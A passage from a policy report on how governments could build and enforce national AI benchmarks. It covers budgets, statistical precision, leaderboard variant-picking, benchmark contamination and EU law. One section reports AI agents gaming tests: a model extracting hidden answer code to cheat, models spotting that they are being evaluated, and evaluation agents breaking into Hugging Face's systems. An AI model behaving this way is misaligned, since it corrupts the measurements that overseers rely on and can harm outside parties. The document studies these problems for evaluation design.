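The evidence for the $5 million figure is weak. Krier and Wang cite the benchmark TheAgentCompany, which they say took 3,000 person-hours, or nearly $1 million in labour, which is over $300 an hour. Xu and colleagues' paper on the benchmark confirms the hours but gives no labour cost, so the dollar figure appears to be Krier and Wang's own estimate. The benchmark's twenty contributors were computer science students, software engineers and project managers. At $50 to $100 an hour, their labour would have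 cost $150,000 to $300,000, or about $900 to $1,700 a task.

Krier and Wang also say that Humanity's Last Exam cost far more than its prize pool, but Phan and colleagues don't report a total. If each of the 13,000 questions received two fifteen-minute reviews, reviewing would have taken 6,500 hours and cost $390,000 at $60 an hour. Adding the prizes brings the total to about $0.9 million, excluding the organisers' salaries. Some reviewers may have been unpaid, which would lower this estimate.

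A rough budget for a Thai medical test assumes that half of 3,000 draft questions will be kept and that doctors and officials cost $60 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | 40 doctors and officials for three days | $58,000 |
| Writing questions | 3,000 drafts, two hours each | $360,000 |
| Checking questions | Two doctors per draft, 30 minutes each | $180,000 |
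| Human baseline | 1,500 questions, three doctors each, six minutes per answer | $27,000 |
| Running models | 20 models at $500 each | $10,000 |
| Staff in the first year | Five people at $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Upkeep and outreach | Two people at $100,000 for two more years | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $1.5 million** |

More than half of this money pays for permanent staff. Academic projects often get that work free because researchers do it for a publication. The same plan would cost about $3 million with American specialists at $200 an hour. So $5 million per test is generous but not absurd, although the calculation behind it is weak.

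TELOS would count as successful if it commissioned five tests, leading developers adopted them, and scores showed early signs of progress. Adoption is the most informative of these criteria, because the office can commission tests just by spending its budget, and higher scores could reflect general progress, as the previous section explained.

ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter*, advice to the US government for the same AI Action Plan, proposes a more modest role for officials. It recommends a central office, perhaps within NIST, to keep a portfolio of important benchmarks, coordinate their use across agencies and report regularly to policymakers. It also recommends that the government take the lead in international standards bodies and fund outside benchmarking organisations, much as DARPA funds research. The foundation is such an organisation and could benefit from the money. Still,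 its plan would be useful to a country that can't afford a TELOS, because a small team can find out which existing tests cover the nation's needs before anyone writes a new one.

### Four attempts to improve a language

National languages are an obvious benchmark subject for a middle power, and several attempts are now old enough to compare. Only one of the fifteen most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data, MMMLU, measures performance across languages. It is OpenAI's translation of MMLU into fourteen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. It ranks eighth in popularity among Western developers and 45th among Chinese ones.

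Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, went directly to a developer. A delegation led by its president visited OpenAI in 2022, and the company announced a partnership when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. About forty volunteers, organised by the Icelandic language company Miðeind, wrote and graded answers to improve the model's grammar and cultural knowledge. This probably cost the state little beyond its existing spending on language technology. Miðeind also contributed Icelandic tests to OpenAI's public collection, but the volunteers mainly provided training material, which OpenAI could use whether or not it cared about the model's score on those tests.

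There is no good evidence that Icelandic improved more than other languages as a result. In OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 scored 76.5 per cent on a machine translation of MMLU into Icelandic, compared with 77.5 in Welsh and 80.9 in Latvian. Latvia had no comparable partnership. The cooperation was probably too recent to affect these scores, and some of the differences may come from the translation software. OpenAI has not published later figures that would separate the volunteers' effect from the general improvement in small languages.

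AI Singapore, a state-funded national programme, developed the SEA-HELM benchmark to test models in Southeast Asian languages such as Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It covers ordinary language tasks, grammar, local culture and safety. AI Singapore worked on it with the Stanford group behind HELM, a well-known American benchmark suite. AI Singapore runs the models itself, so it doesn't need developers' permission to publish a ranking.

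The programme uses SEA-HELM to guide the development of SEA-LION, its own family of models, built partly on open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. This gives Singapore a reliable user for its test, but SEA-HELM is not among the fifteen most popular benchmarks listed by Baack and colleagues. The leaderboard can show that newer models write better Thai, but not whether the test contributed to the improvement.

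OpenAI took the initiative on tests for African languages. The tests in GPT-4o's system card, which cover Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, apparently had no government sponsor. OpenAI certainly used them, since it helped make them. Hausa scores also rose more than English scores, narrowing the gap on the school science questions from about 54 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to under 20 with GPT-4o. But English scores had little room to rise, and the tests came too late to have caused the improvement.

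India is one of OpenAI's largest markets, and in November 2025 the company released IndQA, a test for India, at its own expense. The test has 2,278 questions in twelve languages on subjects such as history, food, law and religion. OpenAI recruited 261 experts to write the questions and marking criteria, then kept questions that its best models answered badly. GPT-5 scored about 35 per cent. OpenAI warns against using IndQA to compare languages, because each language has different questions. A rising score will therefore show that OpenAI's models have improved on the test, but not whether their performance in Hindi or Tamil is catching up with their performance in English.

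OpenAI clearly used the tests in two cases, and in both it had made them itself or helped to make them. The Indian government got a detailed test of Indian culture without paying for it, probably because India has so many potential customers. Iceland has far fewer, and got OpenAI's attention through its president and a group of volunteers. Neither case shows that a frontier developer would adopt a test that a ministry published on its own.

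### Whether uptake depends on American prestige

Critics of the benchmark strategy may object that developers adopt tests from a few famous American institutions and ignore the rest. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, offer some support for this. They weighted each benchmark in a sample of 134 by the attention it had received:

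weight = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

The stars are bookmarks that programmers give to projects on GitHub, a software site. The researchers then divided each benchmark's weight among its authors' institutions. The top three of 424 institutions held nearly half of the total weight, and the United States, China and Britain together produced 83 per cent of the benchmarks.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Cebrian and colleagues had a language model guess the authors' affiliations, and they drew their sample from a register that over-represents well-documented projects in English. Citations and stars measure attention from researchers and programmers, who may like a test that no developer uses in training.

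Baack and colleagues' list of popular tests is more relevant, and it suggests that prestige affects which tests developers use. Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher, was the lead author of MMLU and of MATH, a set of competition problems, and a senior author of Humanity's Last Exam. The top fifteen includes all three, along with an extension of MMLU called MMLU-Pro and OpenAI's translation of MMLU. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 and was the ninth most popular benchmark that year. Developers kept citing it after a public critique in July found that about 29 per cent of its text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research.

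But a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada led the work on the fourth test on the list, MMLU-Pro, and played a large part in the sixth, MMMU, which combines text and images. So a university in a middle power can write tests that nearly every developer uses. Both tests are in English, though, and measure general academic ability, which developers were already keen to advertise. Developers would have been less likely to use a Thai medical test from the same group, so a test's subject may matter more than who wrote it.

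Three of the top fifteen benchmarks are American school mathematics competitions, written for teenagers. They have new questions every year, undisputed answers and thousands of human results. Many governments already run examinations with the same advantages, for doctors, lawyers and civil servants. A ministry could release a recent paper with its marking scheme at almost no cost, and see whether any developer took an interest before spending $1.5 million on a new test. Like most tests on the list, an examination is a poor measure of practical work.

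A ministry may not need every developer to use its benchmark. In 2025, 63 per cent of the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data had citations from only one developer. This makes models harder to compare, but a health service that buys from one company may need only that company to use its test. A government also can't rely on domestic developers to adopt a national test out of loyalty. The developers of the Indian models Param2 and Krutrim-2, for example, report no score on GPQA's hardest questions, although many foreign developers do.

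### Who decides what counts as correct

Disputes about answers are harder to settle in culture, law and history than in mathematics, where a good checker can settle most of them. A test on these harder subjects can push a model towards one side's view. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, argues that countries need "evaluation sovereignty", meaning domestic institutions that can design and audit tests to reflect local languages, laws and risks. She points to studies in India that found language models contain caste and religious stereotypes that Western fairness tests mostly miss.

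The tests that developers use for social bias support her concern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists benchmarks that appeared in major model releases up to March 2026. Developers that tested for bias used BBQ, either alone or with one other test. American researchers wrote BBQ around stereotypes that are common in the United States. A model can do well on it and still make the caste-based assumption, as some Indians do, that a person with a certain surname must be a cleaner. A good Indian test for social bias would have few established competitors.

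Local control doesn't end disputes over what the right answers are, because people within a country disagree too. OpenAI chose the experts for IndQA, and some Indians will dislike an American company deciding what makes a good answer about Hindu ritual or the partition of 1947. Others would trust a panel from their own government even less. C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark built largely from existing exams, includes sections on Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, in which the correct answer is the one the state teaches. Training a model to do well on those sections would also train it to repeat official doctrine.

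One safeguard is to measure how far qualified people agree before a question enters the test. Suppose two historians independently mark a set of model answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They agree on 85 per cent, and each accepts 70 per cent. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

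κ = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

An agreement score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The organisers should choose historians from different regions, religions and political camps, since colleagues from the same department may agree for the wrong reasons. If the historians agree closely within each camp but little across camps, the question is measuring political loyalty.

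The organisers can then mark factual and contested questions differently. The date of a treaty has one right answer, but a question about who was to blame for a war needs a marking scheme that gives points for setting out the main positions and the evidence for each. IndQA's experts wrote weighted criteria for each question, and criteria like these could award such points. Legal questions should name the jurisdiction and the date, because a court may change the correct answer after publication. Humanity's Last Exam avoided much of the difficulty of marking contested questions by banning open-ended questions and subjective interpretation, but a national culture test that did the same would leave out much of what the public cares about.

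The government also has to limit its control over which answers count as correct. CSIS recommends that consortia of universities, think tanks and civil society groups build the tests, so that no single institution's view dominates. A ministry could set the subject and the budget, let such a consortium appoint the experts, and publish their disagreements along with the questions. Developers in other countries would have more reason to trust the benchmark, and a later government would find it harder to rewrite the questions on history.

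## Benchmark design, errors and gaming

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. It can be low even when experts agree on every answer. For example, a model might pass a Thai medical exam by recalling textbooks but misread the abbreviations in a real case note. Construct validity matters especially to a government that wants to influence training, because developers will improve whatever raises the score, which may not be the ability the government intended.

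### Whether a test measures the right ability

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading research conferences. About a fifth of the papers never defined the ability they set out to measure. Of those that did, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition, which is common for ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence for construct validity.

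One of their examples is relevant to a ministry that plans to reuse a national exam. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model with a high AIME score may still fail on larger numbers. A medical exam could mislead in the same way if it left out tasks that a tired student can't reasonably do in three hours.

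When two experts read the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the ones developers cite most.

Another way to check a test is to compare how it ranks models with how other tests rank them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* did this for 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests and knowledge tests ranked the models so similarly that they may not measure separate abilities. Safety tests described as measuring the same thing often ranked the models differently. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, two tests were more likely to produce similar rankings if a language model graded both than if both covered the same subject.

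Accuracy on the bias test BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reads carelessly. A developer could therefore raise its score by improving the model's reading without reducing its prejudice. The comparison doesn't separate out general ability, which raises scores on nearly all tests, and the weak agreement among bias tests may partly mean that bias is several different things. Still, the researchers have released the models' answers, so a ministry could run a new test on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles before spending money to publicize it.

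### How precise a score is

Even a valid test gives only an estimate, because its questions are a sample of those the experts could have written. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that. A score of 70 per cent on 164 questions, the length of the programming test HumanEval, has a margin of about 7 points either way. With 3,000 questions, the margin is about 1.6 points. The Thai medical test budgeted earlier would have 1,500 questions and a margin of about 2.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, all of which doctors have to write and check.

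The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one patient's notes tell us less than ten questions about ten patients, so the true margin may be wider. Comparisons between models are a little easier, because models tend to fail the same questions. If two models' scores have similar standard errors and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

SE × √(2(1 − ρ))

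If two models' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the same as that of a single score. A 4-point lead on a 164-question test is then slightly more than one standard error, so luck alone could easily produce it.

Benchmark authors often ignore this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six tests. In 391 of the 394 pairs of adjacent models they checked, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to rule out chance. Adjacent models on a long list are bound to have similar scores, so the ranking may still separate good models from bad ones. But it rarely gives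 a health service good reason to prefer a model to the one just below it.

### The best of 27 tries

Luck has a larger effect when a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. If a developer makes 27 equally good variants whose scores differ only by independent random error, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. A true ability of 70 per cent would then appear as about 77 per cent on the 164-question test and just under 72 per cent on a 3,000-question test.

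Real variants are not independent, since they usually share most of their training and make many of the same mistakes. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is roughly

2 × √(1 − ρ) × SE

Yang and Chen measured this correlation in a family of small models that shared a base model. Across all individual questions it was 0.90, which would reduce the excess to about 0.6 standard errors. But the published score was a plain average of two tests, MMLU with about 14,000 questions and GSM8K with about 1,300. The shorter test contributed 91 per cent of the random error. For that average, the correlation was only 0.46, and the excess would be about 1.5 standard errors. When they treated whole MMLU subjects as the sample, the correlation rose to 0.92. Without the unpublished scores, an outsider can't tell how much a company gained by trying 27 times.

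*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers on the voting website Chatbot Arena. The team also collected random match-ups from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that developers were testing under false names. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. The team found no private tests by academic laboratories. The site did not require developers to publish all their scores.

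The site turns votes into points. With the usual scale, a model that leads another by g points should win a share of their match-ups equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

To test how much luck affects rankings, the team entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap implies that the higher-scoring copy would beat the other 52 per cent of the time. Both scores had margins of about 20 points, so the gap did not indicate a fault in the voting. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

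The gain from testing more variants is less certain. Singh and colleagues describe a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they put the gain from twenty variants at about 50 points. They could not see the private scores of Meta's variants, so they can't say how much Meta benefited.

Frequent testing also gives developers training material, because users' questions reach the companies whose models answer them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test resembling Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. If a national test had a distinctive style of question, developers could likewise train their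 models to suit that style without improving them much at other tasks.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes on the site and had complained to its organisers about how rarely users saw its models. They disclose this in the paper. Readers don't have to trust them about the experiment with identical copies, because any developer with access to the site could repeat it.

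### Leaked answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, had both of these problems. It uses real bug reports from 12 public software projects. A model receives a report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to fix the bug. Hidden programs check the result. OpenAI found many faults in the original test, so it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and in August 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Most leading developers soon reported their scores on it.

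By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 per cent and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the bug report. Others checked for repairs that the bug report didn't mention.

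About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score was about 84 per cent, and the slow progress from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over six months may have been due more to the test than to the models. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6 percentage points in total. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software.

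OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the official repair or specific wording for at least some problems. Google's model reproduced details of one repair when given little more than the problem's identification number. This could have happened without anyone deliberately copying the test, because developers train on public code, which included the answers. The audit shows that the models had been trained on some answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

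OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, then withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) investigated them, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. A separate group of engineers, five to a task, put the figure at 249, or 34.1 per cent. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

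The engineers thought that 9.4 per cent of the tasks were faulty mainly because their checks could pass an incomplete repair. That leaves about 25 per cent with other main faults, such as requirements missing from the instructions. A model that failed all of those would score at most about 75 per cent, yet the best model scored 80.3. Models were probably passing some broken tasks by guessing the missing requirements or remembering the original repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already removed the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

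OpenAI has an interest in how people measure its products, so its rivals would be wise to repeat these audits. But it reported contamination in its own models and publicly reversed advice it had given less than five months earlier. A ministry with a $180,000 budget for checking questions should expect to miss faults too.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can raise its score without doing the task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) mentions an airline customer-service test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. Taking no action is sometimes right, such as when a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, and the scoring program could not distinguish correctly refusing a request from doing nothing at all.

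More capable agents can look for weaknesses in the scoring. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests how much models can do without help, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

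The result depends mostly on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest comes from its standard method and is a reasonable guide to what the model delivers within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so when a buyer compares two models'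 scores, the difference may be partly due to the instructions.

Problems with an evaluation can cause damage beyond an inaccurate score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI and METR later reported.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment at some length. This may do little harm in a test of medical knowledge, where the developer wants the model to perform as well as it can. Detection is a serious problem in a test of whether a model follows rules when nobody is watching, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get full marks. Fresh questions don't solve this, since the model can pick up clues from the artificial setting.

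### FrontierMath and the life of a benchmark

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The research institute Epoch AI runs the test and keeps nearly all the problems private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but Anthropic, Google and any government that wants to compare the three companies can't check whether it did.

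FrontierMath contained errors even though experts wrote its problems and the problems were private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI changed several scores in January 2026 after finding a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another. In May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 problems and corrected another 12.

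These corrections probably made the test easier to saturate, because a correct solution earns no credit when the official answer is wrong. The reference site systems-analysis.ru dates the completion of Tier 4 to 30 June 2025. About fourteen months later, OpenAI announced a score of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Two of the remaining 43 problems are public, so this would correspond to 40 of the 41 private ones, and Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models.

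Advocates of state benchmarks assume a useful life of five to seven years. MMLU lasted about that long, but it came out in 2020, when models improved more slowly. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months before OpenAI stopped using it, and SWE-bench Pro lasted less than a year. All these newer tests cover mathematics or programming, where developers have strong commercial reasons to improve and computers can check many answers. A Thai medical test might last longer, but if it lasts seven years because no developer trains for it, it will have had no influence.

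A benchmark can serve the ministry's purpose even if models soon reach very high scores on it. If models score 98 per cent on Thai case notes and doctors confirm that they handle real notes equally well, the ministry has the improvement it wanted and needs a harder test only if it wants more. But if models reach 98 per cent because test questions leaked or developers trained them narrowly for the test, the ministry can no longer use the benchmark to measure progress and hasn't got the improvement.

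Replacing questions more often costs more, but not prohibitively so. Under the assumptions of the earlier Thai budget, running the test for six years with one set of questions would cost about $2.1 million, including staff. Writing, checking and trying out a new set every fourteen months would raise the total to about $4.4 million.

Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise faster than this because questions have to get harder as models improve. They assume each step in difficulty costs more than the last, since fewer people can write the questions. They support this partly with pay data from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour for AI work, but how steeply costs rise remains an assumption. They also argue that private producers will spend too little on upkeep, because everyone benefits from a trustworthy score but the producer can charge for only part of that benefit. This is a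 good argument for public money, particularly when the most likely private funder is a company whose own models will be tested.

### Defences and their gaps

| Defence | What it helps with | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | Memorised answers | Training on similar questions; errors in the secret answer key |
| Rotating questions | Old leaks and saturation | Practice for the format; new errors in each edition |
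| Independent audit | Broken questions and detectable cheating | Misconduct in records that the auditor has no right to see |
| Limits on submissions | Lucky picks among many variants | Private practice on a home-made copy of the test |

Many tests lack even the first of these defences. The Hugging Face article cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-out tasks and another five had held out the wrong kind. For example, a benchmark meant to test whether an agent can use an unfamiliar airline website might hold back only new bookings on a familiar one. Questions are also hard to keep secret when testing closed models, because each run sends them through the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the ministry would struggle to detect a breach.

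Secrecy also slows the discovery of mistakes. Outsiders published a critique of Humanity's Last Exam within six months because they could read the questions. FrontierMath's errors were more widespread, and Epoch AI released its main correction more than fifteen months after completing the first three tiers. Esposito and Zhang favour keeping questions in current use secret while publishing how the organisers write, check and replace them. A ministry could also publish each set of questions when retiring it, so that critics could find errors in time for the next edition.

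New editions of a benchmark make it harder to follow progress. If the best score falls from 80 to 72 per cent, the new model may be worse or the questions may be harder. The organisers can find out by running some older models on both editions. If those models also lose about eight points, the fall is due to harder questions. This works only while the older models remain available, and a developer can withdraw a closed model at any time.

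Auditors need access, which they usually get through an agreement with the company they are examining. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. A state testing body with legal powers might get better terms, but searching a developer's training data for paraphrased test questions would still be a large undertaking.

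Limits on submissions are easy to impose and reduce the effect of luck quite well. Singh and colleagues suggest that a developer should have at most three private variants on Chatbot Arena at once. With three independent variants of equal quality, the best score is on average about 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with about two standard errors for 27 variants. Because the developer could enter three more the following month, Singh and colleagues also want the site to publish every score permanently. Neither rule prevents a company from writing a thousand similar questions, practising on them privately and entering once.

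### What it costs to run the tests

Running a model on older tests is a minor expense. Researchers have reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent, so a small team can get a rough ranking cheaply. Testing agents costs far more, because each task may involve hundreds of steps and no one can shorten the task without changing what it measures. The Hugging Face article reports that the best method for choosing a smaller set of agent tasks saves only half to about 70 per cent of the work. Other methods save 99 per cent on many simpler tests.

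One run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 for one agent. Running nine models on nine benchmarks once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. On a set of web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42 per cent.

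A buyer also can't learn much about reliability from a single run. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If it had the same 60 per cent chance on every attempt at every task, it would have passed only about 2 per cent of tasks eight times in a row (0.6⁸). So the agent could do some tasks dependably and others only occasionally, and one run doesn't show which tasks are dependable. Running every test eight times would have cost the Holistic Agent Leaderboard about $320,000.

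The Thai budget sets aside $10,000 to run 20 models once. If the ministry replaced its exam questions with a simulated hospital and each run cost as much as the most expensive run of GAIA, it would pay about $57,000 to run every model once, or $450,000 to run each one eight times. It could save most of the $450,000 by running all 20 models once and repeating the test only for the two or three that hospitals might buy.

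## Test results as a condition of purchase or sale

A developer that dislikes a published benchmark can leave it out of its launch announcement and lose very little. It loses sales, however, if buyers must require a minimum score. If hospitals may buy only products that score at least 80 per cent on a medical test, a developer that ignores the test cannot sell to them. The government then does not have to rely on journalists and rival companies to take an interest in its test.

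### Procurement, licensing and general market rules

Public procurement is the mildest form of access condition, because only companies that want to sell to the state have to take the test. A ministry writes the test into its tenders. This usually needs no new law, since public buyers can already set quality requirements as long as they treat bidders equally. They can also award marks for the test score instead of setting a pass mark. Suppose a hospital gives 60 per cent of the marks for price and 40 per cent for the test. A product with 70 marks for price and 90 for the test gets 78 overall, and loses to a cheaper product with 80 for each. If the hospital swapped the weights, the product with the higher test score would win by 82 to 80.

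Sector licensing also covers private buyers. A regulator for medicine, banking or insurance requires every product sold for a certain use to pass the test, whether the buyer is a private clinic or a state hospital. A developer whose product fails can still sell the same model to schools and shops.

A general market rule requires companies to pass a test before they offer an AI service to the public. This form of condition puts the most revenue at stake for the developer, but it is also the riskiest for the country, which loses the whole service if the developer refuses.

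A pass mark gives a developer no reason to improve a model that already meets it. If the pass mark is 80 per cent, a developer whose model scores 85 does not need to reach 95, whereas on a leaderboard every extra point may help its marketing. Pass marks therefore work best when they are set slightly above the leading models' scores, and the government has to keep raising them.

### A medical test for France

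An April 2026 proposal details an access condition for France. The Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS), the national health authority, would work with university hospitals and medical academies to commission 3,000 questions from paid clinicians. The questions would cover diagnosis, French treatment guidelines, French drug names and medical law. HAS would keep them secret, refresh them every year and publish the scores of all frontier models.

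HAS would then require a minimum score from any AI system marketed in France for clinical decision support, and would update that minimum every two years. The national health insurer would not pay for diagnosis assisted by software that had not gone through the test, and hospital tenders would refer to the score.

The proposal budgets $10–20 million to build the test and $2–3 million a year to maintain it, which looks sufficient. Under the assumptions of the earlier Thai budget, each finished question takes about six hours of expert time, including time spent on rejected drafts. At $100 an hour, 3,000 questions would cost $1.8 million. That would leave at least $8 million of the construction budget for staff, trials in real hospitals and lawyers. Replacing all the questions every year would use most of the maintenance budget.

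HAS would also need a rule about retakes. A product with a true ability exactly at the pass mark has an even chance of passing each time. With four attempts on fresh questions, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.5⁴). Averaging all of a product's attempts would remove most of this advantage. Companies could still train a product narrowly for the exam, so HAS would have to check a sample of its answers to real hospital cases.

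According to the proposal, OpenAI and Anthropic would respond by giving French medicine priority in their next training runs, but they may not have to. The company that sells a clinical product is often not the one that trained the model inside it. The seller could pass the test by connecting an existing model to a searchable library of French guidelines. French doctors would get a better tool, but the next frontier model might know no more about French medicine than the last one. To influence training, HAS could test the models without such aids, but the score would then be less informative about the products that doctors use.

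### How much room EU law leaves

HAS mainly advises on whether public insurance should pay for a medical device. It does not decide whether the device may go on sale. In the European Union, a manufacturer can sell a device in every member state once it has a CE marking, which for riskier products requires an inspection by an independent body.

France has tried to go further with software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. A decree of November 2014 made certification compulsory from January 2015. HAS set the requirements, which included showing drug prices and letting doctors prescribe by generic name, and accredited bodies issued the certificates. Philips France and Snitem, the trade association for medical device companies, challenged the decree in France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

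In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, the Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. Such software needs a CE marking, after which its manufacturer can sell it throughout the Union without a further procedure "such as a new certification". The April 2026 proposal closely resembles the 2014 decree, because HAS would again set national requirements for software that already has a CE marking.

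The judgment interpreted a 1993 directive that the European Union has since replaced with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which keeps the same principle. Its Article 24, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, forbids member states to "refuse, prohibit or restrict" the sale of devices that comply with the regulation, unless the regulation provides otherwise. According to JD Supra, France's Conseil d'État took a similar view in another case brought by Snitem, about a 2016 decree that required manufacturers to file a summary of each device's characteristics. The court held that member states should not add their own conditions for selling devices to those of the CE marking. Under the EU AI Act's first recital, member states likewise may not restrict the marketing or use of AI systems unless the act explicitly allows it.

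EU law protects most products marketed for clinical decisions from an extra French test, and the proposed rule would not reach a general chatbot that doctors consult, because its developer doesn't market it for that use. Under the regulation, a product's purpose is the one its manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions or in advertising. The Court of Justice noted that general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it.

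France has more freedom over what it pays for, because the regulation leaves the organisation and financing of health care to member states. The national insurer could probably refuse to pay for untested software, and hospitals could ask for the score in their tenders. A rule that favoured French companies might still break EU law. Because public insurance pays for most French health care, losing reimbursement could hurt a company almost as much as a sales ban.

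The regulation also lets hospitals make devices for their own use if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Member states may restrict the manufacture and use of these devices, so France could probably require the test for a diagnostic tool that a hospital built on an open-weight model.

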